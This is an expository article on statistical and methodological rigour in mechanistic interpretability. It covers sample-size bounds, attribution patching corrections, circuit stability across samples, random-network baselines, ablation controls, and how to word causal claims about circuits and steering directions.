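Some fine-grained claims also hold up. In the second XOR network, the four formulas had 12 perfect placements between them, and all 12 used the same neuron to signal whether both inputs were 1. A researcher could defend that claim without knowing which formula the network follows. But the claim depends on the swap test. When labellings only had to fit the activity, half of the 24 for one of the network's circuits gave this neuron a different gate.

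In Pythia, previous token heads and induction heads, which carry out the standard copying procedure, belonged almost entirely to the universal core. Connections found in only one condition were much less stable, with only 1% to 2% of them appearing in all three samples. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that the models copy with these two kinds of head than for a list of every connection involved.

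Circuits that pass the same test may have no component common to all of them. If either of two neurons is enough for a task, one search may return the first neuron and another the second. Even when every pair of circuits overlaps, there may be no component that all of them share, as with {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c}.

A claim about a group of neurons can hold even when its individual members are replaceable. Goodfire's experiment supports the claim that removing the 18 neurons together changes the answer to "Simba", but not that the model needs each of the 18. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A researcher can therefore describe what a group represents without claiming that any one member is necessary.

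Making a claim coarser doesn't always make circuits agree on it. Mahale's equal-sized circuits disagreed 27% of the time about whether a behaviour depends mostly on early, middle or late layers, which is about as coarse as a claim about location can be. Anyone who reports such a location should either check it with several methods or name the method that produced it.

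## How small an effect, and on which inputs, can a test detect?

Some differences between circuits are due to chance, because researchers test on a sample of prompts, and another sample would give slightly different results. Suppose one explanation predicts that a circuit gives the model's answer on 90% of prompts and another predicts 84%. On 50 prompts, the predictions differ by only three answers, and chance could easily produce that difference. The test could separate these explanations with enough prompts.

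### How many inputs does a test need?

For any metric between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of inputs that is always enough. The average over n independent inputs is within ε of the true average, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires ln(40)/0.005, or about 738, inputs. Keeping it to at most 0.01 requires 18,445, because making the error five times smaller multiplies the number of inputs by 25.

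A researcher who scans many components and reports the most impressive one needs more inputs, since a component may look good by luck. To correct for this, Asiaee recommends dividing δ by the number of components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, this raises the number of inputs needed from 738 to 1,732.

The formula doesn't apply directly to logit differences, which have no upper limit, or to faithfulness scores, which can exceed 100%. Researchers can clip such scores, so that 130% counts as 100%, but they then measure a slightly different quantity.

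### Looking at the results early

Hoeffding's inequality applies when researchers look at the results once, after a number of inputs fixed in advance. In practice, they often look after 100 inputs, then after 500, and stop when the result seems clear, which gives them another chance to be misled with every look.

Certified Interventional Fidelity, which Asiaee published in July 2026, gives bounds that hold however often the researcher looks. The simplest version spreads the total risk δ over all possible stopping points:

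δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ. After 2,000 inputs, the margin of error is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single planned look.

Another version narrows the margin by taking account of how much the scores vary. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each new score Y:

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(Y − m))

The gambler sets the stake λ using only earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore rule out any m for which the capital reaches 20. When scores vary little, the capital grows quickly if m is wrong.

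Asiaee tried both versions on circuits for the sentences about Mary and John, measuring how much of the clean behaviour each circuit restored. After 2,000 inputs, the betting version had a margin of about 0.005. It needed 102 inputs to show that a circuit of 13 heads restored at least 90% of the behaviour, while the simpler version needed 1,875. But a circuit of three heads reached the same threshold after 110 inputs, so reaching it is no evidence that the task needs the other ten heads.

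The guarantee covers the average of one metric over a stated population of inputs and interventions. In a test on an image classifier, one simplified network matched the original 99.0% of the time when each internal value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A bound on the match rate at 10% doesn't apply at 50%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method doesn't establish whether an explanation captures the network's causal structure.

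The method also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that the average still describes the original population. This doesn't always reduce the number of tests needed. In one borderline case, showing that fidelity was at least 90% took a median of 3,800 tests when past failures guided the sampling, compared with 1,217 when the sampling was random.

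### When gradients stand in for patching

Patching each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads on 738 inputs takes over 100,000 runs, and larger models have many more heads. Researchers often use attribution patching instead, which estimates the effect from the gradient g, the rate at which the metric changes as a component's activity changes:

estimated effect = g · δ

Here δ is the change in activity that patching would make. One backward pass gives the gradients for every component. The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly with the activity. Suppose the metric is a², where a is the activity, and patching moves a from 1 to 2. The true effect is 4 − 1 = 3, but the gradient at a = 1 is 2 and δ is 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2.

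Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for the curvature of the response:

corrected effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the example, the new term is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which brings the estimate to 3. Earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched neuron, but Zhang and Wang found that most of the error comes from the curvature of the later layers' response. The correlation between the two curvatures was only 0.04.

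They compared the estimates with real patching for 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "later year" task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" so that the second year is after 1973.

| Model and task | Gradient only | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps |
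|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, later year | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M, the patch changes the activity so much that a single correction overshoots and makes the estimate worse. Splitting the change into five smaller steps fixes this. On factual prompts, no version of the correction helps much, and the errors, at about half the range, are too large to support any claim about effect size.

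Such errors can also leave an important component out of a circuit. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by its gradient, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang suggest dividing the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to find results that need checking. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were wrong by that much. A flagged estimate may still be right, so the real patch is needed to check it.

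### How much do circuits change between samples?

Even exact patching gives different results on different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect, and it often exceeded the mean when they estimated the effects from gradients instead.

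Averaging reduces this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. But when researchers use a cut-off to turn these averages into a circuit, the circuit can still differ between samples, because a connection just above the cut-off in one sample may fall just below it in the next.

To see how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap. They drew prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, then searched for the circuit again with gradient-based methods. They did this 100 times for each of three models and three tasks. On average, two circuits for the same model and task shared 56% of their combined connections. When they generated fresh prompts instead, the average was 79%.

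Changing the method could have a larger effect. For the later-year task in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 28 connections and another gave one with 10. The overlap was 8.6%, which works out to three shared connections. The two circuits gave a different answer from the model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so their error rates alone would give no reason to prefer either.

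Some of the instability may come from poor circuits. On the sentences about Mary and John, every circuit found in that Llama model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The overlap measure also weights all connections equally, so it could miss a stable core when minor connections change. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such a core in Pythia, although their test could have missed slight differences between circuits.

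Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80% across at least 100 bootstrap samples. That is a sensible minimum for a claim that lists particular connections, but it matters less for a claim that some small set of connections is enough for the task.

### Would an untrained network give the same result?

Testing more inputs can show that an effect is real, but not that it is related to what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

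The paper recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of random copies,

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

A small p means random networks rarely do as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

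In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from the activity of BERT, an older language model, whether a film review was positive. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from results on 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. When the task was to identify parts of speech, the classifiers did better on BERT than on the random copies only at the middle layers.

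BERT's other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the input words and survives a pass through random layers. The comparison tests whether training added anything the classifier can use. In a third experiment, on the locations of places, the last layers of a small Pythia model did beat a version with random layers.

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports the result in its title, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the features that autoencoders found in random transformers as apparently interpretable. Features that people can label are therefore weak evidence that the network learned those concepts. Interventions on directions also need to be tested on random networks, as Makelov and colleagues showed with a randomly weighted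 MLP.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. A trained network could pass because it learned something other than the proposed mechanism. Researchers can make the comparison more demanding by randomising only one block of layers or using a copy of the trained network saved partway through training.

### Was it the content or the size of the change?

An ablation removes what a component computed, but it also shifts the residual stream, and some parts of a network may be sensitive to any shift of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated the two effects in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention with Mamba blocks, which process a sequence by updating a running state.

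They ablated each block by replacing its output with its average, and recorded how much each number in the output changed. As a control, they applied the same changes in shuffled order. If the ablation changes four numbers by (3, 0, −1, 0), the control might change them by (0, −1, 0, 3). The control change has the same size and is made at the same place, but its direction no longer depends on what the block computed. The content effect is how much more damage the ablation does than the control.

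In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the control lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Removing an attention block lowered accuracy by 0.49 points on average, compared with 0.18 for a Mamba block, but shuffled changes in the same places largely reproduced that difference. The attention blocks also come later in each stage, so the difference may depend more on position than on the kind of block.

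These intervals are narrow because Kousar and Zia tested every intervention on the same 50,000 images. Hoeffding's inequality would give each accuracy, taken separately, a margin of 0.6 points, which is larger than the damage they wanted to study. Comparing results image by image removes most of the noise, since the large majority of images get the same answer either way.

Comparing an ablation with the control can detect the effect of content where content matters. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, the real ablation was up to 4.2 points worse than the control. But in that model's first layer, the control caused a drop of 10.1 points and the real ablation a drop of 1.4. Shuffling can move large changes into places where the network normally has small values, so the control can be unusually harmful even when its changes are the right size overall. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second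 control in MambaVision that kept each change in place and flipped some of the signs. Its average was nearly the same as the shuffled control's.

Another explanation for the small content effect in MambaVision is that removing a block does little damage in the first place. Relative to the damage, the content effect on accuracy was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision model, 0.91 in DeiT-Small and 0.24 in Swin-T, another attention-only model. By this measure, MambaVision doesn't differ much from Swin-T.

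Removing all six attention blocks together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the individual effects. Shuffled changes to the same blocks, arranged so that they still reinforced one another, lowered it by only 7.8 points. These results support the claim that the attention blocks jointly carry content the classifier needs, but they don't establish what most of the blocks contribute individually.

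### Failures that an average hides

A circuit can match the model's average score while differing from it on most inputs. If it does slightly worse than the model on 80% of prompts and much better on the rest, the averages may be equal. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) therefore includes a test that counts how often the circuit outperforms the model and how often the model outperforms the circuit. Another test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's performance is still related to the full model's. A third checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary connections.

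Two circuits that researchers built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed two tests, and the circuit for completing Python documentation passed one. The other two, for the Mary and John task and the later-year task, passed none, although the paper describes the discovered circuits as far from random.

A circuit passes these tests if the researcher finds no significant evidence against it, so a small sample makes passing easier. Kousar and Zia instead counted two kinds of damage as equivalent only if the whole interval for the difference lay within 0.10 points of zero, so too few images would have made their test fail. Anyone who claims that a circuit and a model behave alike should use this kind of test.

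In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which a circuit's predictions differ most from the full model's. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted prompts, which supplied the activity outside the circuit. For each of the million pairs, they measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

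| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%. So the circuit for Mary and John does badly even on average by this measure, which covers the whole vocabulary and not just the two names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also mixed prompts more freely than earlier work had, letting the corrupted sentence differ in its object and place as well as its names. Their test is therefore harsher than the one behind the 87% faithfulness score.

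The worst cases for this circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The later-year circuit gave the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases, so the claim that it works throughout its task is better supported than the same claim about the first circuit.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes single-input faithfulness as highly non-monotonic, meaning that it can get worse as a researcher adds connections to the circuit. An incomplete circuit may match the model on one prompt by coincidence and stop matching it when the circuit is more complete.

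Inputs that the model gets wrong are particularly useful for testing a circuit. Suppose a model is right on 90% of prompts and a circuit is always right. They agree on 90% of prompts, but the circuit explains none of the model's errors. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) defines the set of inputs that the model gets wrong so that researchers can score circuits on it separately. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) instead tests each circuit on other variants of its task and measures how much its faithfulness drops.

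Rare failures are hard to find by sampling. If a circuit fails on one prompt in a thousand, a random sample of 738 prompts has a 48% chance of containing no failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculated how many independent inputs are needed to put an upper bound on the worst cases. A fairly tight bound on the 99th percentile takes 1,049 inputs at 95% confidence, and one on the 99.9th percentile takes 31,236 at 99.9% confidence. Their million pairs reused the same prompts, so they count as only about 1,000 independent samples for this purpose. Their sentences about Mary and John also mentioned only eight objects, so a bound from that sample would not apply to sentences with other objects.

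## How should a claim be worded so that its test supports it?

A bound on a circuit's errors applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so researchers who report the bound also need to describe the prompts. Two surveys suggest that papers often omit such conditions or use words that imply more than their tests showed.

### How often does the wording go too far?

Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers and placed each on Pearl's causal ladder twice, once for its method and once for its wording. Probing, in which a simple classifier reads a concept from a model's activations, shows only an association, so it goes on the lowest rung. Ablation, patching and steering go on the middle rung. The word "predicts" goes on the lowest rung, "mediates" on the middle one, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" on the top one. A claim has a gap if its wording is higher on the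 ladder than its method.

Of the 185 claims they scored, 53.5% had a gap (95% interval about 44% to 63%). Most gaps were one rung wide, typically because a paper had found some components by patching and then wrote that they "encode" or "perform" something. For 12.4% of the claims the gap was two rungs, as when a paper used only probing and concluded that the model "encodes" a concept. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of gaps, 64%. Lack of space doesn't seem to explain the gaps, since the rate was about 53% both in abstracts and in the rest of the papers.

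Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 read the papers, picked out the claims and placed them on the ladder, using a codebook with worked examples. The human researchers defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples, and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers. About 16% of these needed correction, mostly because the model had recorded the wrong place in the paper. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then classified all the claims again.

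The models' ratings of the wording agreed only moderately. They scored 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, below the 0.6 that the team had set in advance as the threshold for substantial agreement. The ratings of the methods scored 0.66. DeepSeek V3 found a gap between wording and test in 34.4% of the claims, and Mistral Large in 65.6%. Opus 4.5 found one in only 41.9% with a fixed prompt instead of an interactive session. The figure of "about half" is therefore less certain than the interval of 44% to 63% suggests.

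Joshi and colleagues list further reasons for caution. The codebook ignores hedges, so "may encode" counts the same as "encodes". "The circuit" may just mean "the circuit we found". When they excluded 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases like these, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also say nobody should cite the survey as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable. Several groups have independently replicated one of the papers that the survey uses to illustrate strong wording.

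The codebook also defines the top rung of Pearl's ladder too broadly. That rung is for claims about what would have happened in a particular case. "The circuit" implies uniqueness and "computes" implies a role, but neither is about a particular case. The survey better supports the narrower conclusion that researchers often use such words after tests that show only that a component matters.

Lin and Liu looked for the assumptions that connect a result to a causal claim. For activation patching they name three: the circuit includes every causal route, patching doesn't activate a dormant parallel route, and the metric captures the behaviour of interest. They examined ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method, and found no section devoted to such assumptions. Six papers discussed the assumptions in part, and four did not state them. Five presented a measure such as faithfulness as support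 for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true.

Only one person coded those ten papers. Two people then coded a set of 30 from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. They also found no section on assumptions, but an abstract is very unlikely to contain one, so this adds little to the result from the ten full papers.

The two coders agreed 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, a kappa of 0.26 after correcting for chance. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a validation measure in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements. They argue that the low agreement strengthens their case because it shows that papers don't state assumptions in a form readers can easily recognise, but unclear coding rules could explain it just as well.

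### What the proposed norms require

Joshi and colleagues' checklist is the least demanding of the proposals and takes a few minutes to fill in. A researcher writes down the quantity measured, the rung of the method, the rung of the claim, the alternatives not ruled out, the conditions varied to test robustness, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies. If the claim is on a higher rung than the method, the researcher has to run a stronger test or choose a weaker word, such as "correlates with" instead of "implements". Comparing the rungs would catch a paper that claimed a cause but used only probing. The comparison does not distinguish between competing explanations on the same rung, so for those the checklist depends on how seriously the researcher takes the list of alternatives.

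Lin and Liu ask for more work, but only from papers that use causal language. They would require such papers to make five disclosures:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that is supposed to establish the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is violated, or a finding that would count against it.
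5. Explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

They illustrate this with Wang and colleagues' circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, using the three assumptions about patching. There is already evidence against two of these assumptions, which shows why the fifth disclosure matters. Wang and colleagues themselves reported backup heads that do more of the copying after the name movers are ablated, so the intervention activates a parallel route. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso later found that the circuit's predictions differ greatly from the model's over the whole vocabulary, so the logit difference leaves out much of the behaviour. Listing the assumptions would have helped readers know which later results to watch for, though it would not have improved the circuit itself.

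Hu and colleagues offer a way of reasoning rather than a fixed template. They ask researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, then find out whether the network uses the information in that unit, what role the unit plays, how the roles of different units fit together, and which parts of the account still hold when conditions change. Each answer depends on how the researcher measures.

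An example from Hu and colleagues shows why a claim of causal relevance is weaker than a claim about a causal role. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate effect partly reflects the shock to the circuits that receive the region's signals, so it doesn't show what the region does. Testing a role requires predictions about what should change and what shouldn't. This is a harder standard to meet than disclosure because it takes new experiments. It is also harder for a reviewer to enforce, since Hu and colleagues accept that one study may address only some of the questions and may return to earlier ones.

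These norms apply when a paper is written, but later work can change which wording is justified. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, start from two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right and that their methods had prevented a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues propose an open platform where researchers could post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time. Users would propose and debate guidelines based on recurring lessons, and experts would help verify them. A tracking system would record which experiments and other claims each claim depends on.

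Such a system would suit claims about mechanisms, because a claim that once fitted the evidence can become too precise for it when somebody thinks of a new rival explanation. But the platform would depend on unpaid checking, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would be little use without active participation. They want the guidelines to set minimal requirements and warn against using them as definitive checklists, because a study that passes a checklist may look more rigorous than it is.

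### Graded verdicts

Mechanistic Validity is a website that sets out a framework for grading claims about circuits. Its home page names no author or institution, so the framework has only its arguments to recommend it. The taxonomy page gives 16 May 2026 as the date of the last update. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* defines five levels, each of which also requires the evidence for the levels below it:

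| Verdict | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A testable prediction and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism does more harm than removing random parts of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism is enough for the behaviour, and removing it harms this behaviour much more than unrelated ones |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds for new prompts or another model size |
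| Validated | Within stated limits, researchers know what every component does and have confirmed a new quantitative prediction |

Two further verdicts are "disconfirmed" and "underdetermined". A claim is underdetermined when several explanations fit the evidence about equally well. The weakest kind of evidence limits the verdict, so a strong causal effect can't make up for an unreliable measurement. A full verdict also includes the strongest and weakest evidence, the next experiment needed, and the scope of the claim. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* recommends one of the two levels after "proposed" as the default for most work on a single model and task.

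Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* grades Wang and colleagues' circuit as causally suggestive and close to the next level. It lists gaps in the evidence, including that nobody has systematically tested whether removing the 26 heads also harms other tasks, and that the 87% faithfulness score has no confidence interval. The grading contains mistakes, however. In places it treats 87% as the drop caused by ablating the circuit, when it is the share of the logit difference that remained after Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads. It also accepts that the evidence matches a claim about an algorithm, but later says no valid evidence supports such a claim. The list of gaps is therefore more trustworthy than the grade, and readers can check it themselves.

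### Choosing the words

The norms differ on how strong a claim "encodes" makes, though it is one of the most common words in the field. Joshi and colleagues' codebook puts it on the top rung, but their checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim* places it in between, above "predicts" and below "mediates". If a paper used probing to show that a model "encodes" plurals, its claim would match its evidence under the checklist but exceed it by two rungs under the codebook. A researcher can avoid the problem by stating the result itself, such as "A linear classifier can tell singular from plural at layer 8 with 90% accuracy."

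Joshi and colleagues similarly noticed that the verbs in two papers whose wording matched their evidence well mostly described what a method did, such as a probe failing to generalise, instead of what the model does internally.

For interventions, the choice of words depends on the test and on which part of the claim they express. This table gives the strongest wording that each test can support by itself:

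| Axis | Ablation | Activation patching | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | "The behaviour depends on this component" (or, after a joint ablation, "on something in this set") | "This component carries a difference between the two prompts that affects the output" | "Adding this vector at this layer changes the behaviour, and other vectors may do the same" |
| Role | "The network uses something in the component's output that varies with the input" (optimal ablation only) | "What it carries depends on property P" (if the prompts differ only in P) | "The later layers respond to the vector with more of this behaviour" |
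| Range of inputs | "On average, for prompts like these" | "On average, for pairs of prompts built like these" | "On average, for prompts like these, though some may respond differently" |
| Size of effect | "Performance falls by this much with this replacement, after any self-repair" | "Copying in this direction moves the output by this much" | "At this strength, the behaviour changes by this much and coherence falls by this much" |

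No entry in the table uses "the mechanism", "stores" or "is responsible for". Combining tests can support stronger wording than any single entry, as when Arditi and colleagues both added and removed the refusal direction.

A method cannot support some wordings of a claim, however well a researcher carries it out. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* calls these cases category errors and gives the example of using ablation to show what a component represents.

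### A template for claims

A claim has to name the intervention, the inputs and the metric, because changing any of these can change the result. It also has to name the unit and give the size of the effect with its uncertainty, so that readers can tell how small a difference the test could have detected. Finally, it should say which rival explanations the test has excluded and which remain. Together, these give a template with seven parts:

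> When we [intervention] [unit] on [inputs], [metric] changes by [effect, with its uncertainty]. This excludes [rivals]. These explanations remain: [rivals].

The same form works for claims that one head has an effect and claims that a whole circuit is faithful, since Asiaee treats both as averages over inputs and interventions. The method used to calculate the uncertainty should fit how the researcher collected the data, including whether they looked at the results before deciding when to stop.

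The list of excluded rival explanations should contain only those that predicted a different result. Researchers usually exclude a rival by using a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a paper on whether a model's explanations of its own decisions draw on what actually drove them, describes a good control, which compares the components with the largest effects to a random set of the same size and kind from the same layers. If the chosen components do much better, the researcher can exclude the explanation that any similar set would have done as well.

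If the two sets do about equally well, the effect may be spread over many components, or the measurement may be too noisy to find the important ones. The same paper therefore requires a check, on a separate part of the data, that the test has enough power. A researcher who reports a null result should fill the template's effect slot with the smallest effect the test could reliably have detected. "We found no effect" is uninformative if the test would have missed anything smaller than half the logit difference.

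### "This head is a name mover"

One of Wang and colleagues' name movers is a good first case, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues later patched it in both directions. With their numbers, the claim becomes:

On 1,000 template sentences, replacing this head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names lowered GPT-2 Small's logit difference by 0.294 on average. The reverse replacement raised it by 2.575. The head therefore does not give later layers the same output on every sentence. Its output may encode something other than a name, and the head may have other functions in other text.

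A full report would add an interval to each number. Wang and colleagues' other evidence also justifies adding that the head attends mostly to the remaining name and that its weights would copy a name it attended to. This matters because the patching result alone is also consistent with a head that passes on the position of a name. The *Lens* page of Mechanistic Validity calls the step from "this head is in the circuit" to "this head is a name mover" the field's "most common silent overclaim". In this case, though, the framework's case study accepts the label as well supported because the weights independently confirm it.

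Still, "name mover" suggests that the head copies names specifically, and that it does so in any kind of text. The head might copy any word it attends to. To test this, a researcher could take ordinary text, force the head to attend to a chosen word, and measure whether that word's score rises. If the score rises only when the chosen word is a name, the label fits. If it rises for all the chosen words, "copying head" would be more accurate. The researcher should also ablate the head on text without names, since a large effect there would mean that the head also does something the label doesn't describe.

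Such a test will rarely show that a claim holds in every case or in none. Mechanistic Validity recommends reporting coverage, the share of tested cases in which the claim holds. If the head copies the name in 230 of 300 cases, the coverage is 77%, and the wording of the claim should make clear that the other 23% are unexplained. A phrase like "the head's main role" would leave out those unexplained cases.

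### "These neurons are the circuit"

Goodfire's 18 "Lion King" neurons show what is left of this claim when the evidence is a single group ablation:

Removing 18 particular neurons from Qwen3-32B lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24 on a riddle about *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability at 0.91. This rules out the explanation that removing any 18 neurons from those layers would have the same effect. Removing a smaller or different group might lower the probability as much, and the neurons might only supply a constant that later layers need.

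With only one riddle, the researcher can't give an interval for riddles in general. Trying several wordings of the question and many random groups would show how much the result varies.

The original wording implies at least four more things: that the 18 neurons are enough for the task, that each is needed, that certain connections join them, and that no other group of neurons would be enough. A researcher can test whether the neurons are enough by keeping them and ablating the other neurons in the same layers, whether each is needed by restoring one at a time while the rest stay ablated, and whether the connections exist by path patching. Replacing the neurons' activations with values from other riddles, as Yavuz did with questions about capital cities, would show whether the activations carry anything specific to this riddle.

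Nobody can test the fourth directly in a model of this size, because there are far too many groups. Mechanistic Validity recommends writing "a circuit faithful to" a behaviour "under" a named procedure, at least until a second procedure with different assumptions has produced a circuit for comparison. Even this wording is too strong for the Lion King neurons without the test that measures faithfulness, which keeps those neurons and ablates the others.

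Agreement between two procedures would support a claim about the components that both found, but it would not establish that the circuit is unique, because both could miss the same alternative. If researchers have searched a limited set exhaustively, they can make a strong claim about that set, such as "no other subset of these 12 neurons changes the answer". Yavuz ran this kind of search and often found two separate subsets that each worked, so even within 12 neurons it would often have been wrong to call one of them "the circuit".

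### "The model has an honesty direction"

Suppose a researcher has built a vector from pairs of honest and dishonest answers and steered a model with it. With invented numbers, the claim might become:

> Adding this vector at layer 15 raised the share of honest answers on 400 new questions from 60% to 80%, with a 95% margin of about 6 points on the increase. Average coherence fell from 90 to 84 out of 100. Twenty random vectors of the same length raised honesty by at most 3 points, which rules out the explanation that any vector of this length would have the same effect. Other vectors might work equally well, this one might represent something other than honesty, and the model might not use it without steering.

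(The margin treats the steered and unsteered answers as independent samples. A comparison question by question would usually give a narrower one.)

The main difficulty is the word "honesty". If the honest examples were also more formal than the dishonest ones, the vector might be a formality direction. Joshi and colleagues therefore say that a label applies to a direction together with the contrast that produced it. A researcher could test for this problem with new examples in which honest answers are casual as often as formal, checking whether the vector still distinguishes honest answers from dishonest ones. The metric can also confuse honesty with knowledge, because a model that becomes better at looking up facts will make fewer false statements without becoming more honest. The questions should therefore be ones that the model can be shown to know the answers to.

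Saying that a model "has" an honesty direction requires evidence that the model uses the vector when nobody is steering. Researchers usually check whether activity varies along the vector on ordinary prompts and whether removing this variation changes the behaviour. However, Makelov and colleagues' toy network passed both checks along a direction it didn't normally use, so the researcher should also find out which earlier components write along the vector and which later ones read from it. If all these checks succeed, "the model has an honesty direction" is a fair summary. "*The* honesty direction" would still be too strong, since work on refusal found many directions with similar effects.

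### What does careful reporting cost?

The rewritten claims are much longer than the originals, and a paper made up of them would be tedious to read. Researchers can instead state the full claim once and then use a short label. For example, a paper can use "name mover" freely once it has defined it as "a head that attends to the remaining name in these sentences and raises its score". Readers may misunderstand the label if it appears without its definition in an abstract or another paper, so the abstract should at least name the model, the kind of test and the kind of inputs.

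Patching one head in both directions takes four runs per pair of prompts, or 2,952 runs for the 738 pairs that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of 0.05 on a score between 0 and 1. Adding 20 random heads as controls raises the number of runs per pair to only 44, because all the heads share the two unpatched runs. The total of 32,472 runs is easy with GPT-2 Small but may take a lot of compute with a model thousands of times larger.

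A researcher can often avoid more testing by changing the claim. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that the number of tests needed to certify a claim about a circuit grows with the inverse square of the distance between the circuit's true score and the claim's threshold. If a circuit restores 91% of a behaviour, showing that it restores at least 90% takes about 100 times as many tests as showing that it restores at least 81%, because the distance is 1 point instead of 10. The weaker claim is the better choice if nothing important depends on the difference.

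Sections on assumptions would also demand attention from reviewers. Lin and Liu accept that these sections could turn into boilerplate, and they want reviewers to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones, but their own coders' low agreement suggests that this would be difficult. The template has the same weakness, since a researcher can fill the list of remaining rival explanations with easy ones and leave out the one most likely to be right.

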